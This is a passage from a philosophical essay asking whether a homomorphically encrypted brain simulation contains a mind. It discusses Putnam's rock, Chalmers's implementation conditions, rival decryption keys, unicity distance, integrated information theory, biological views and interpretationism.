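Another contributor compared Alice with an ordinary brain, which looks to an untrained observer like a lump of meat and shows no sign of how it works or why it should be conscious. Nobody concludes from this that the brain's owner feels nothing. The comparison fits Bob's first impulse, but the untrained observer can learn more by studying neuroscience. However long Bob studies Alice's ciphertexts, he won't learn even whether she is writing a proof or a recipe, so he has to base his beliefs about her on what he knows of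 her program and how it started.

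## Does the encrypted machine hold one mind, many or none?

If you need a key to find a mind in the ciphertexts, a different key might find a different mind there. The same numbers might decrypt to John Smith being tortured under one key and to John Smith on a beach under another. You could then say that the machine contains both minds, or that it contains none until someone picks a key. Either way, it would be hard to argue that the machine itself is running the torture.

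This is a new version of an old objection to functionalism. A *reading* is a rule that assigns computational or mental contents to a machine's physical states. Decrypting with a key is a reading, and so is counting high voltages as 1 and low ones as 0. The objection is that anyone free to choose the reading can find any program in any object.

### The rock and the wall

Hilary Putnam stated the objection most exactly in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's construction before answering it. The construction uses a rock and a program that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute for seven minutes. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep disturbing it. Putnam can therefore define "A" as every condition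 the rock passes through in the odd minutes and "B" as every condition in the even ones. Under these definitions, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. A longer table could match each moment of the rock's history to a moment in John Smith's, and then the rock would be running John Smith.

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* credits Ian Hinckfuss with an older example, a pail of water standing in the sun. If these claims and functionalism are all right, every rock has every mind. An encrypted simulation would differ from the rock only in that somebody once wrote the table down.

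Chalmers replies that a physical system must do more than go through the right sequence of states to run a program. A program also specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arise, such as that the machine would go to state D if it were in state C. A system runs the program only if all of these conditionals are true of it. Putnam's rock fails even for the states it goes through, since a slightly warmer breeze would have pushed it into conditions that the table doesn't cover. The table also has no entries for states that the program could have been in but wasn't.

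He then repairs Putnam's argument as far as he can by adding two parts to the rock: a clock, which ticks through a fixed sequence whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. Each dial setting provides a fresh sequence of conditions, so there are enough to represent every state of the program, and each condition leads reliably to the next. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every program that takes no input, as long as the program's states have no internal parts. For programs that take input, a record of all the inputs so far can take the place of the clock. A device that outputs 0 whatever is typed would, if it had a dial and such a record, count as testing whether each number is prime and then outputting 0 either way.

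Chalmers's remedy is to describe programs by their parts. The state of a brain simulation is a long list of values, and each value changes in a way that depends on some of the others. He requires each value to have its own physical region, and the rules for how the values change to hold for every combination of values. A rock could satisfy this without having the right structure only if every region kept a record of what all the regions had done. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, more than any realistic object could store.

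Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replaces Putnam's general claim with a weaker one, that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program does in one run. He denies that what would have happened in other circumstances can make the difference between a mind and a rock. John Smith's replay raises the same puzzle. The dispute has limited bearing on encrypted minds, because a wrong key usually fails to fit even what actually happens.

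### Does the brain's causal layout survive encryption?

When a machine encrypts a simulation gate by gate, each bit of the simulated state has its own ciphertext and each gate has its own operation. In the toy scheme with secret key 101, the machine multiplies 712, which encrypts a 1, by 511, which encrypts a 0, and the product decrypts to 0. If the hidden 0 had been a 1, encrypted as 407, the product would have been 289,784, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 101 and so decrypts to 1, as an *and* gate requires. Any other encryption of 1 would have given the same answer, as long as the noise stayed within its limit. So the conditionals that Chalmers asks for are true of the encrypted machine, including those about bits that never occur. He also suggests requiring that the same mechanism produce every transition of a given kind, rather than a separate rule for each. The encrypted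 gate meets this requirement too, since the machine multiplies in the same way whatever the ciphertexts are.

Someone who studied only the patterns in the encrypted numbers would miss the structure of the computation. *Representation biases* (2025) uses homomorphic encryption as its extreme case of a system whose computation bears no simple relation to the visible form of its representations. Each step produces a new ciphertext that decrypts to the original computation's value at that step, but the structure isn't visible in the ciphertexts themselves.

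In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) hold that a system whose states correspond to a program's has the organisation that matters for consciousness only if those states are the system's own, meaning that the differences between them affect how the system behaves. If the states belong only to an observer's encoding, they may stop following the program as soon as someone disturbs the system.

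Encrypted bits pass that test, as the exchange of 511 for 407 showed. It is harder to say whether a hidden bit makes a difference of the right kind. Exchanging 712 for 306, which also encrypts a 1, changes the later ciphertexts just as thoroughly as exchanging it for an encryption of 0 would. A lamp attached to the machine could light up whenever the bit was 1 only if the key were built into the lamp. The hidden bit makes a difference only to other hidden bits. A functionalist can answer that this is the difference that counts, since the firing of one simulated neuron has to affect other simulated neurons, and it does. But anyone who thinks the states of a mind must differ in some physically simple way has a reason to treat encrypted minds differently from ordinary digital ones.

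Unlike the toy example, efficient schemes pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and spread each number across all of it, so the values no longer have their own regions. Chalmers expected exceptions to his rule about regions, such as virtual memory, where a value moves from place to place and a pointer keeps track of it. He suggests saying that such a system runs a more complicated program with a purely mathematical relation to the original. For a packed ciphertext, that relation is decryption, which is as definite as a pointer, though nobody can follow it without the key.

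If the owner encrypts the program as well as the data, an outsider can trace only the layout of a universal machine. This alone doesn't remove the mind, because an ordinary interpreter also has its own layout, and Chalmers allows a machine to run a program indirectly, by running another program that runs it. The brain's pattern of influence still exists among the hidden bits, but the outsider can no longer use the visible layout as evidence for it.

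Even a perfect visible layout doesn't guarantee a mind. Regev's security proof uses a sham public key, a table of random numbers, that destroys any message encrypted with it. An outsider could run a brain simulator's circuit on the resulting ciphertexts and trace every connection between simulated neurons, but the ciphertexts passing along those connections would encode no bits.

### When the reading does the work

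To play chess with a waterfall, you would need one procedure for turning a chess position into a starting condition of the waterfall and another for turning its final condition into a good move. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that some labelling of the conditions would make this work, but that finding it would almost certainly mean working out the moves yourself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use one and needs about the same time and memory. More generally, he argues that calling two computations equivalent is an empty claim unless translating between them takes less computing power than the computations themselves.

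An encrypted simulation whose owner has the key passes easily, because decryption takes far too little computing to do the simulated person's thinking.

In the forum post *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, the author imagines simulating your torture to predict how you would behave. To avoid blame, he disguises the simulation. He adds the numbers describing you to those describing some rocks, runs the physics on the sum, runs it separately on the rocks, and subtracts the second result from the first. This assumes that the physics is linear, so that running it on the sum gives the same result as running it on each part and adding the results. He argues that he never simulated you. Other contributors replied that he had simulated you and the rocks together, and that the disguise changed nothing about the program he ran. He later agreed that his argument failed and marked the post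 as invalid.

You could also describe the author's sum as a man on a beach plus whatever is left when you subtract the man from it. To get the man's future from the run, you would have to calculate the future of the leftovers and subtract it. That takes as much computing as simulating the man directly, so the run doesn't help. The author's own subtraction is different because he did all the computing it needed, on the rocks as well as on the sum.

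The rule is harder to apply when the key is lost. If a brain simulation takes 10¹⁵ multiplications per simulated second, simulating an eighty-year life takes about 2⁸¹. At a security level of 128, finding the key takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is more than a hundred trillion times as many. An outsider who wants to know what John Smith would say therefore gets no more practical help from the machine than from a waterfall, so this reading fails if a reading has to be useful to somebody.

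However, searching for a key doesn't simulate anybody. The search gives a short number that decrypts every state of the run, including states that the machine hasn't reached yet and states that would have followed from different inputs. The labels on the waterfall cover only the chess positions that you have already solved. The complexity reply was meant to exclude readings that already contain the computation, and a 16,384-bit key is too short to hold a brain state, let alone eighty years of them. The reply therefore excludes the man on the beach but not John Smith. Excluding him too would require the separate claim that a reading counts only if somebody could feasibly find it.

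*Free agency and determinism* (2021) illustrates a drawback of that addition. The paper seeks to define when one machine really simulates another, and considers a conjecture that relies on "simple" functions to recover the simulated machine's states. It then describes a universal machine that keeps everything encrypted except the part it needs for the current step. No simple function can break the encryption, but according to the paper, each simulated state intuitively still comes into being on the machine, in encrypted form, at the corresponding step and not before.

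### Why rival keys rarely work

Some rival readings of the machine describe the same mind. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns every *and* gate in the circuit into an *or* gate, but this only renames the states and leaves all the connections between them in place. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects, so the state that makes John Smith scream and try to get away is pain under either set of names. To be an experience of the beach, it would need a different pattern of causes and effects.

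A wrong key usually doesn't give a consistent pattern. The next table shows how the ciphertexts 712 and 511 decrypt with the right key and with two wrong ones. Results inconsistent with the gates are in bold.

| Ciphertext | Key 101 (right) | Key 91 | Key 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 511 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 712 + 511 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| 712 × 511 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 712 × 511 × 712 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

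With 91 as the key, 712 is 16 below the nearest multiple of 91 and decrypts to 0, and 511 is 35 below its nearest multiple and decrypts to 1. Their sum should therefore decrypt to 1. But 16 and 35 make 51, which is more than half of 91, so the multiple nearest the sum is 40 below it. The sum therefore decrypts to 0, and the reading fails at the first operation.

The toy example proves nothing about real schemes, because some wrong keys can pass a handful of operations on small numbers by chance. With the other wrong key, 93, both bits are 0 and every row of the table is consistent, while the right key fails in the last row because its noise overflows without bootstrapping. In a longer computation, a wrong key would have to pass by chance at every gate. Its remainders are usually large, so sums and products keep wrapping around, and each new bit agrees with its gate about half the time. If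 the agreements behave like coin tosses, the number of surviving keys halves with every gate. Even 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ candidates would be down to about one after 16,384 gates, which a brain simulation at the rate assumed above would run in less than a billionth of a simulated second.

One rival reading of the toy scheme needs no key: even ciphertexts count as 0 and odd ones as 1. When you add or multiply whole numbers, their parities follow the rules for *exclusive or* and *and*, so this reading fits every gate and gives a consistent history however long the machine runs. But whether a fresh ciphertext is odd or even depends on the random number q that the owner chose when encrypting. So the history is that of a brain simulator run on random bits, which don't describe a brain.

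Bootstrapping rules out this reading and nearly all the others, because every refresh relies on the encrypted copy of the secret key. If you read the whole machine with a rival key, the refreshed bit equals the old one only if the encrypted copy decrypts to that same rival key, or to another that works just like it. The right key meets this condition because the owner put an encryption of it there. Decrypting the copy with a rival key would give a random number instead, and from then on your reading would describe a machine that was decrypting with the wrong key.

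### How much ciphertext pins down the key

In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much ciphertext you need before only one key gives a meaningful result. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* calls this amount the *unicity distance* and defines it as the point at which the expected number of *spurious keys* (wrong keys that still give a meaningful result) falls to zero.

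To see where the number comes from, suppose there are 2ᴴ equally likely keys, and that a wrong key turns n bits of ciphertext into a random string of n bits. Meaningful strings are rare because meaningful data are partly predictable. If each bit has R bits of redundancy, only about one string in 2ⁿᴿ is meaningful. The expected number of spurious keys is then roughly 2ᴴ⁻ⁿᴿ, which drops to about one when

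n = H / R.

The unicity distance is the length of ciphertext beyond which you should expect only about one key to give a sensible decryption. *Information Theory ma187s* (2005), a set of course notes, calculates it for a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. The key amounts to about 59.54 bits and each letter of English has 2.7 bits of redundancy, so the distance is about 22 letters. For a key of 256 random bits and data with half a bit of redundancy per bit, it is 256 / 0.5 = 512 bits. Nobody knows how redundant a brain state is. But even with only one redundant bit in a million, the distance would be 256 million bits, far less than the roughly 10¹⁵ bits in the state of John Smith's brain.

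This is an estimate because it assumes that wrong keys produce random strings. The lecture notes *Unicity Distance* derive the formula as a lower limit on the number of spurious keys, so a badly designed cipher could leave spurious keys however long the ciphertext is. The calculation also assumes that ciphertexts are no longer than plaintexts, but in homomorphic schemes they are much longer. The estimate is unnecessary if the machine comes with an honestly made public key, because that key and the ciphertext together allow only one plaintext.

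A one-time pad never reaches the unicity distance, the length of ciphertext at which only one meaningful decryption is expected to remain. Each new bit of ciphertext uses a new bit of key, so the number of meaningful decryptions keeps growing. But to write down a pad that decrypts the ciphertext into a simulation of John Smith on a beach, somebody has to run that simulation first. The pad then plays the same role as Putnam's table, which matches the states of a rock to the states of a computation.

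One contributor to the torture puzzle overlooked this difference between long keys and pads, and concluded that homomorphic encryption proves the waterfall argument. He proposed a key with as many bits as the simulated state, random enough that every possible state has some key that decrypts to it. The computation needed grows only moderately with the size of the state, but the number of possible keys doubles with every extra bit. If every key yielded a valid history, about N units of work would produce 2ᴺ simulations for an N-bit key. He thought that you must then accept that so little work creates this absurd number of minds, deny that encrypted minds feel anything, or say that some of the histories have feelings while others just like them have none.

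The argument rests on a false premise. An N-bit key has 2ᴺ possible values, but almost all of them produce a history that breaks at the first few gates or the first refresh. To make them all work, you would have to change the key after the fact to suit each state, as with the one-time pad, and then the keys would contain the extra simulations.

### Two minds on purpose

A machine can nevertheless be designed to support two good readings. Shagrir describes an electronic gate with low, middle and high voltage ranges. It outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low one if both are low, and a middle one otherwise. If only high voltages count as 1, it is an *and* gate. If middle voltages also count as 1, it is an *or* gate. Another of his gates is an *and* gate under both readings, but when both inputs are middle voltages, it computes "0 and 0" under one reading and "1 and 1" under the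 other. He argues that an engineer could use such parts to build a machine that satisfies all of Chalmers's conditions twice over, with one mind that sees a red ball and another that sees a blue one.

Three voltage ranges aren't quite enough for this. If a *not* gate receives a middle voltage, its output has to count as 1 under the labelling where only high voltages are 1, and as 0 under the labelling where middle voltages are 1 too, but no voltage meets both conditions. Adding a fourth range and labelling the ranges differently would fix the problem, but each wire would then carry two separate bits, and the machine would look much more like two machines that share their wiring.

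Chalmers accepts that one piece of hardware can have two minds, as a computer might if it ran two AI programs at once. But Shagrir's *Can a brain possess two minds?* argues that this is a problem for the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, partly because it undermines the idea that the mental supervenes on the physical. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* argues that any computer with a mind would have many at once, each unaware of the others, and that thinking therefore isn't computation. That paper uses the computer scientist's notion of computation, though, and acknowledges that Chalmers uses a different one.

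In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach make the most direct attempt to build two minds into one ciphertext. They simplify the integer scheme by leaving out the noise. A bit x becomes c = x + pq, where the secret key p is a prime number, and you decrypt c by dividing it by p and taking the remainder. They then choose ciphertexts that can be decrypted with either of two keys, for example 3 and 5.

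| Ciphertext | Decrypted with 3 | Decrypted with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

A string of these four numbers can encrypt any two messages of the same length at once. The scheme computes *and*, *or* and *not* with ordinary multiplication and subtraction, without using the key. For instance, 10 reads as 1 with the key 3 and as 0 with the key 5. *Not* 10 is 1 − 10 = −9, which correctly leaves remainder 0 with the key 3 and remainder 1 with the key 5. The scheme has no noise to overflow, so both readings stay correct however long the machine runs. Suitable numbers provably exist for any two different primes.

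They derive a contradiction as follows. Suppose a program gives the same outputs as a person, and two systems with the same outputs for the same inputs have the same experiences. One ciphertext encrypts a video of somebody asking the person's name under one key, and a video of a cat playing with yarn under another. If you encrypt the question with the first key, run the program on the ciphertext and decrypt with the same key, the whole process behaves like a person hearing the question, so the experience must be that of hearing it. If you do the same with the cat video and the second key, the experience must be that of watching a cat. But the program's run on the ciphertext is the same in both cases. If the experience of that run depends only on the program and the ciphertext, it has to be identical to two different experiences.

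They also consider whether the origin of the ciphertext matters. If it does, the same ciphertext might come with yet another experience when a random number generator produces it, and they conclude that nobody could know which ciphertext to use. This step is weak because, if origins matter, somebody who wants to simulate a person hearing the question can encrypt the question and run the resulting ciphertext.

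The main contradiction depends on each run having exactly one experience. The run in Wegloop and Vach's example has two inputs, and anyone who accepts Chalmers's case of two programs on one computer would expect two experiences. The arithmetic supports this. Calculating with remainders on division by 15 is equivalent to calculating separately with remainders on division by 3 and by 5, so the number 10 represents 1 in the first simulation and 0 in the second. Wegloop and Vach note that their method could run two video calls with as many runs of the encrypted program as one call would need. However, each run has to handle longer numbers because the ciphertexts need room for both keys, so adding a second mind still takes more computation.

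The same arithmetic limits how many simulations this trick can produce. Under any working key, a ciphertext c must be a multiple of the key or one more than a multiple, so the key must divide c × (c − 1). If c has L binary digits, fewer than 2L prime numbers can divide this product. The exceptions are 0 and 1, which decrypt to the same value under every key. Computing on N-digit numbers can therefore produce at most a number of simulations roughly proportional to N, far fewer than 2ᴺ.

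Wegloop and Vach consider letting a run have every experience that one can interpret it as simulating. They reject this because they think it would also attribute experiences to everything else. They calculate that in a shaken box of sand you could pick out bits (the position of this grain, the position of that one) that happen to match the program's input at the beginning and its output later. But you can make that selection only after seeing how the sand moved, and nothing in the box corresponds to the program's gates. Had the input been different, the same grains would not have given the right output. The two-key ciphertext meets Chalmers's conditions and the sand does not, so one can hold that a run has more than one experience without holding that everything has every experience.

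The paper also starts from an assumption that most functionalists reject, that experience depends on outputs alone. This would make even a giant lookup table conscious. The paper partly acknowledges the problem, saying that its argument shows only that similar behaviour is not a sufficient reason to expect similar experience, and that simulations might still be conscious in some way.

The construction also does not carry over to the schemes that an encrypted simulation would use. It has no public key. If one honest public key had two secret keys, every bit encrypted with it would have to decrypt correctly with both, so the two keys would agree on every such ciphertext. The construction also has no refresh step, so the machine never has to contain a copy of the rival key. And without noise it offers no security, as Wegloop and Vach partly acknowledge by saying that the scheme is not necessarily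 secure. An outsider could quickly find both keys from the four ciphertexts in the table and read both minds. For these ciphertexts, c × (c − 1) comes to 210, 90, 30 and 240. The largest number that divides all four is 30, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. The keys are 3 and 5, and 2 gives the reading by odd and even, which nobody had to plan.

An owner can unambiguously run several people in a secure scheme by packing them into the same ciphertexts under one key, so that each multiplication advances all of them. An outsider can count the ciphertexts and work out how many brains would fit, but can't feasibly tell how many slots contain a brain rather than only zeros.

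## What do theories that require more than computation say?

The arguments about keys and readings mostly depended on the assumption that a computer running the right program could contain somebody. Many scientists and philosophers reject this and think that even an unencrypted simulation of John Smith lacks something a mind needs. Most of them would say the same of an encrypted simulation, but on some views encryption adds another obstacle, and on a few it matters whether anyone has the key.

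### Aaronson's arrow of time

Aaronson, whose talk made the encrypted brain well known, explores the idea that, as an extra condition for consciousness, matter must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into large, stable records. A brain might do this when the jostling of a few ions decides whether a neuron fires. Meeting this condition would not be enough for consciousness, since much the same happens all the time in stars and asteroids.

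An ordinary computer also leaves irreversible traces, because it gives off heat, but the traces play no part in what it computes. It has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a description that can be obtained without destroying the machine and that predicts its behaviour very accurately, treating any quantum randomness as outside noise of a known kind. A Geiger counter has one too, but nobody knows whether a brain does. If the exact arrangement of the sodium channels in its neurons matters, that data might be impossible to collect without destroying the brain.

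He defends the condition by arguing that it would remove many puzzles at once. If a conscious being can't be copied, you don't have to wonder whether you would survive being emailed to Mars. If a computer runs your brain simulation three times to catch errors, you don't have to count three minds unless each run amplifies its own fluctuations. He admits that he has no independent argument he finds convincing, and he introduced the published talk as "for entertainment purposes only".

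Aaronson says the encrypted brain "might no longer work" because the amplified fluctuations would be "in the clear" and would leak information. A machine could measure thermal noise, encrypt each measurement with the public key and feed it to the simulated neurons, but an outsider could read the noise before it was encrypted. This leak seems harmless, since outsiders can already supply their own inputs. The machine would still fail his test, however, because a computer with a random number generator has a clean digital layer.

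A simulation would pass only if the fluctuations arose in the parts that carry the mind's state. Engineers might achieve this in a plain simulation by using analogue circuits as noisy as neurons, but it is hard to see how they could in an encrypted one. A random change to a ciphertext usually either disappears at the next refresh or corrupts the ciphertext, so the machine must suppress noise to work. Encryption therefore strengthens Aaronson's doubt, whoever has the key.

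Aaronson's proposal seems to permit torturing a machine that begs for its life. He replies that it is unclear what killing means if you can restore the victim from a backup, and that you could in principle run the computation backwards and "untorture" it. This reply works better for killing than for torture, because a backup gives the victim back its future but doesn't settle whether it suffered before you restored it. Undoing an event in Aaronson's strict sense also means reversing every physical trace of it, including the light that has left the earth. No ordinary computer can do that, because it overwrites its memory and gives off heat.

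Others object that a mind shouldn't depend on whether somebody later reverses it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of the talk imagined a computer, Alice, that sheds her waste heat into a sealed room. A quantum coin toss then determines whether the heat escapes into space for good or the whole system runs backwards to its starting state. Everything before the toss is the same in both cases, so it makes no sense to say that Alice was conscious in only one of them. When a commenter on Aaronson's blog raised a similar case, he answered that the possibility of reversal is already a clue that nobody is conscious there, even if the reversal never happens.

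Under that answer, Alice's experience depends on how well the room is sealed instead of on the toss. The contributor preferred to require only that Alice shed heat into her immediate surroundings. Ordinary computers do that too, so this weaker condition gives no reason to exclude encrypted simulations.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed *integrated information theory* (IIT) in 2004. It is an attempt to infer from features of experience what a physical system must be like to have them. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) claim that an experience exists for itself, whatever outside observers know, and infer that a conscious system must have causal power over itself. They also claim that an experience is unified, from which they infer that the whole system must have powers that its parts lack.

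The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is how much a system's causal structure changes when you divide it in the way that makes the least difference. If two switches each copy the other's last position, cutting the connections between them destroys everything the pair does, so the pair is integrated. If each switch copies only its own last position, the cut changes nothing and Φ is zero. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

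Φ is meant to explain why the cerebellum, which has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, seems to contribute almost nothing to consciousness. People who lose most of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but don't report diminished experience. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas the parts of the cortex interact closely.

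Conventional computers also have a modular design, and Tononi and Koch conclude that they "would experience next to nothing" even while simulating a human brain faithfully. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this holds whatever software the computer runs. In such a computer, simulated neurons don't act on each other directly. The processor fetches a number that represents one neuron, updates it, stores it and moves on to the next. The physical causes are transistors, which are wired the same way whether the computer is simulating a brain or calculating a payroll.

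Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply IIT to pairs of small systems made of on/off units. One system in each pair is a basic computer that simulates the other exactly. By IIT's measures, the two don't have the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. The simulated neurons don't count as a system at some higher level either, even though IIT's measures are applied at every possible scale. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that the measures depend on physical connections, and a virtual system has none of its own.

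Encrypting the simulation changes the numbers in the computer's memory and the program that works on them, but not the computer's wiring. If a theory makes experience independent of outside observers, then whether an observer has the key can't matter.

Different hardware could change this conclusion. Christof Koch argued in a talk for MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, that human-level consciousness requires *neuromorphic* machines, whose physical layout imitates the brain's. Suppose engineers built one with a physical component for each of John Smith's neurons, and it was conscious according to IIT. To encrypt it, they would have to replace each component with a large block of circuits that does arithmetic on ciphertexts. The new machine's Φ might be high or low. Either way, under IIT its experience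 would depend on the causal structure of those circuits, not on what the ciphertexts decrypt to. The decrypted record could therefore show a man in pain while the machine felt something quite different.

The theory has strange consequences for encryption hardware. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson notes that even a thermostat has a small Φ, and argues that some very simple devices have an enormous one. One example is a device that only multiplies lists of numbers by a *Vandermonde matrix*, a table used in error-correcting codes. Many lattice schemes use the same kind of matrix to multiply polynomials, so an encryption chip might, depending on its wiring, have a higher Φ than a human brain even if it was only multiplying encrypted zeros.

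Testing IIT also poses a problem, known as the *unfolding argument*. Engineers could lay out the successive steps of a network with feedback loops one after another, so that signals only travel forwards. Over any fixed period, the new network would respond to every input just as the old one did. IIT would still imply that the old network is conscious and the new one is not, so no experiment on their behaviour could support that claim. Studies of brains do provide evidence for the theory. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is complex and widespread in people who are awake, but local or uniform in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. This suggests that integration matters for consciousness in brains, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a computer could be conscious without it.

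### Biological views

John Searle held that brains produce minds through their biology. In Aaronson's summary, Searle holds that we are conscious and the encrypted brain is not, because only we have "biological causal powers". Aaronson complains that Searle never says what these powers are.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth questions whether computation could be enough for consciousness. He argues in *The illusion of conscious AI* that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean division between its "mindware" and its "wetware". Even a single neuron is biologically complicated, so it is unclear what a program copied from a brain would leave out. Seth suggests that consciousness may come from being alive. *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine* describes a more limited suggestion from the philosopher Ned Block, that even if consciousness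 is a matter of computation, the computing may have to happen through electrochemical processes.

In a 2026 *Nature* comment, quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?* (2026), Seth, Block and Tononi call consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least in today's kind of digital silicon systems. On their reasoning, the unencrypted simulation of John Smith feels nothing, so encrypting it removes no experience.

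Encryption could still matter on a biological view if the computer were made of living neurons. Suppose engineers grew a network with one living neuron for each of John Smith's and made them fire as his do. A biological view might allow that this network feels what he feels. Suppose instead that they used living neurons as the logic gates of an encrypted simulation of him. The tissue might still feel something, but its activity would depend on the ciphertexts, so two encryptions of the same pain would make the neurons fire in unrelated patterns. If what tissue feels depends on how it fires, we would have little reason to expect this tissue to feel John Smith's pain, even if the key were available.

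Wegloop and Vach also come close to this position. They argue from their two-key ciphertext that algorithms can't determine experience, and suggest that it may depend on the physical process itself. In that case, the machine has whatever experience its physics gives it, regardless of the two different stories the keys yield.

### Bodies, surroundings and company

On some theories, a mind needs a body, an environment to act in, or other people to talk to. If simulated versions are enough, an encrypted simulation can provide them. The encrypted state can include John Smith's body, his street and his neighbours, and the neighbours can talk to him without the key because nothing is encrypted from their point of view.

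If the body has to be real, the key matters. An unencrypted simulation could control a robot. Without the key, an encrypted one could still receive the robot's camera images, but it couldn't move the robot, because somebody would have to decrypt its commands to the motors first.

Seth connects consciousness with how a living body regulates itself to stay alive. A robot that had to find its own charger would imitate this a little. Without the key, even that is impossible for John Smith, because nothing he decides can make the power supply last longer.

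However, it is hard to believe that someone stops having experiences when he loses control of his body. Tononi and Koch point out that a sleeper can be immobile and unresponsive while dreaming vividly. She can tell you about the dream if you wake her, but she was having it anyway. A defender of these theories could say that a mind needs a body only to develop. John Smith had a body until somebody scanned his brain, so he would meet that requirement even after the key was lost.

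The same applies to a requirement that minds be able to communicate. If they must be able to communicate with us, a castaway would stop having a mind once he had no way to contact us. If communicating with anyone is enough, a simulation containing two people who can talk to each other meets the requirement.

### Does a mind have to be interpretable?

*Interpretationism* is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be something that an interpreter could make sense of by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, argued that we make sense of a chess computer in this way when we predict that it will protect its queen. Interpretationism is mainly a theory of thought, but Dennett thought that there was no further fact about experience to explain. The encrypted simulation is a hard case for interpretationists because whether it has beliefs and desires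 depends on what "could" means when the key is unavailable.

"Interpretable" might mean that somebody could feasibly interpret the system. It can't mean that somebody actually does, because a hermit has beliefs even when nobody is interpreting him. On the feasibility reading, the encrypted John Smith would have a mind while the key exists and lose it when the last copy of the key is destroyed, however far away that happens. Interpretationists might accept this more readily for beliefs than for pain, since they already define beliefs partly by their relation to an interpreter.

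Some medical cases give a reason to be wary of this version. Tononi and Koch describe patients who lie mute and motionless but can respond to instructions by activating particular areas of the brain, which a scanner detects. Before scanners existed, no doctor could have interpreted such patients, but they still had thoughts. An interpretationist can answer that the scanner was always physically possible, whereas no physical computer could break the encryption. That is a real difference, but it is odd that whether someone has beliefs should depend on the length of an encryption key.

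People inside the simulation also interpret one another. John Smith's simulated wife, for example, knows what he wants for dinner. An interpretationist who excludes her has to say that she isn't a genuine interpreter, but the only reason to doubt that she is one is that she is encrypted too. Her testimony can't prove that either of them has a mind, because it counts only if she has one, but the same is true when humans interpret each other.

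If being interpretable in principle is enough, the lost key makes no difference, because an interpreter with unlimited computing power would still find John Smith. Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* supports this version. He holds that a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient description of the data than listing every bit, whether or not anyone can find that description. In the decrypted record, "he heard a noise and turned round" sums up the changes in a huge number of simulated neurons, and a short key is enough to get from the ciphertexts to that record. If the machine was set up with a sham public key, there is nothing to interpret even in principle, so this version correctly implies that there is no mind there.

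### Preferences and agency

Aaronson, Tononi and Seth propose conditions for experience. Some ethicists think that a being can matter morally without experience, because it has preferences or is an agent with its own goals. They argue that most people would respect a stranger's wishes about his own life even if they were sure that overriding them would make him happier, so people seem to value something besides how he feels. It doesn't follow that preferences matter in something that has no feelings. Few people would make a special effort to help an unfeeling machine that wanted only to make paperclips.

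If having preferences is enough to be a moral patient, there is a stronger case that an encrypted simulation contains one. On the usual functional account, a preference is a state that combines with beliefs to guide behaviour. John Smith's wish to leave the room makes him walk to the simulated door, and the causal chain from the wish to the walking survives encryption. This requires neither living tissue nor a high Φ. *What we are is more than what we do* denies that computers are conscious but accepts that they may soon be able to do anything a human can. One could therefore accept IIT and still think that the encrypted machine contains someone whose wishes matter morally, even though he feels nothing.

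Some of his preferences may concern the world outside. If he wants his real daughter to be happy, her life can fulfil or frustrate that wish though he will never hear about it, as with the wishes of the dead. Losing the key doesn't remove this preference, but it prevents outsiders from learning that he has it.

It is less clear that the encrypted John Smith is still an agent without the key. One reason to think that a machine really has goals, rather than that observers are reading them into it, is that it steers its surroundings towards particular results. If an unfeeling machine turned whole planets into paperclips, its aim would be obvious to any observer. When the key is available, Smith can affect the outside world through whoever decrypts his instructions. Without it, he can steer only his simulated surroundings, and no outsider can detect that he is doing so. If agency requires power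 over the outside world, he stops being an agent when the key becomes unavailable. But a prisoner who can only pace his cell is still an agent, so acting within the simulation is probably enough.

The table shows whether each kind of simulation meets each view's condition for having a mind. In the last three rows, the condition is for mattering without experience. "Without key" means nobody has the key.

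| What the view requires | Plain simulation | Encrypted, with key | Encrypted, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible amplification of fluctuations | Not on digital hardware | No | No |
| High integrated information | Not on a conventional computer | Not on a conventional computer | Not on a conventional computer |
| Living tissue | No | No | No |
| A real body to control | If connected to one | If somebody decrypts the commands | No |
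| A body and company, simulated or real | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A feasible outside interpreter | Yes | Yes | No |
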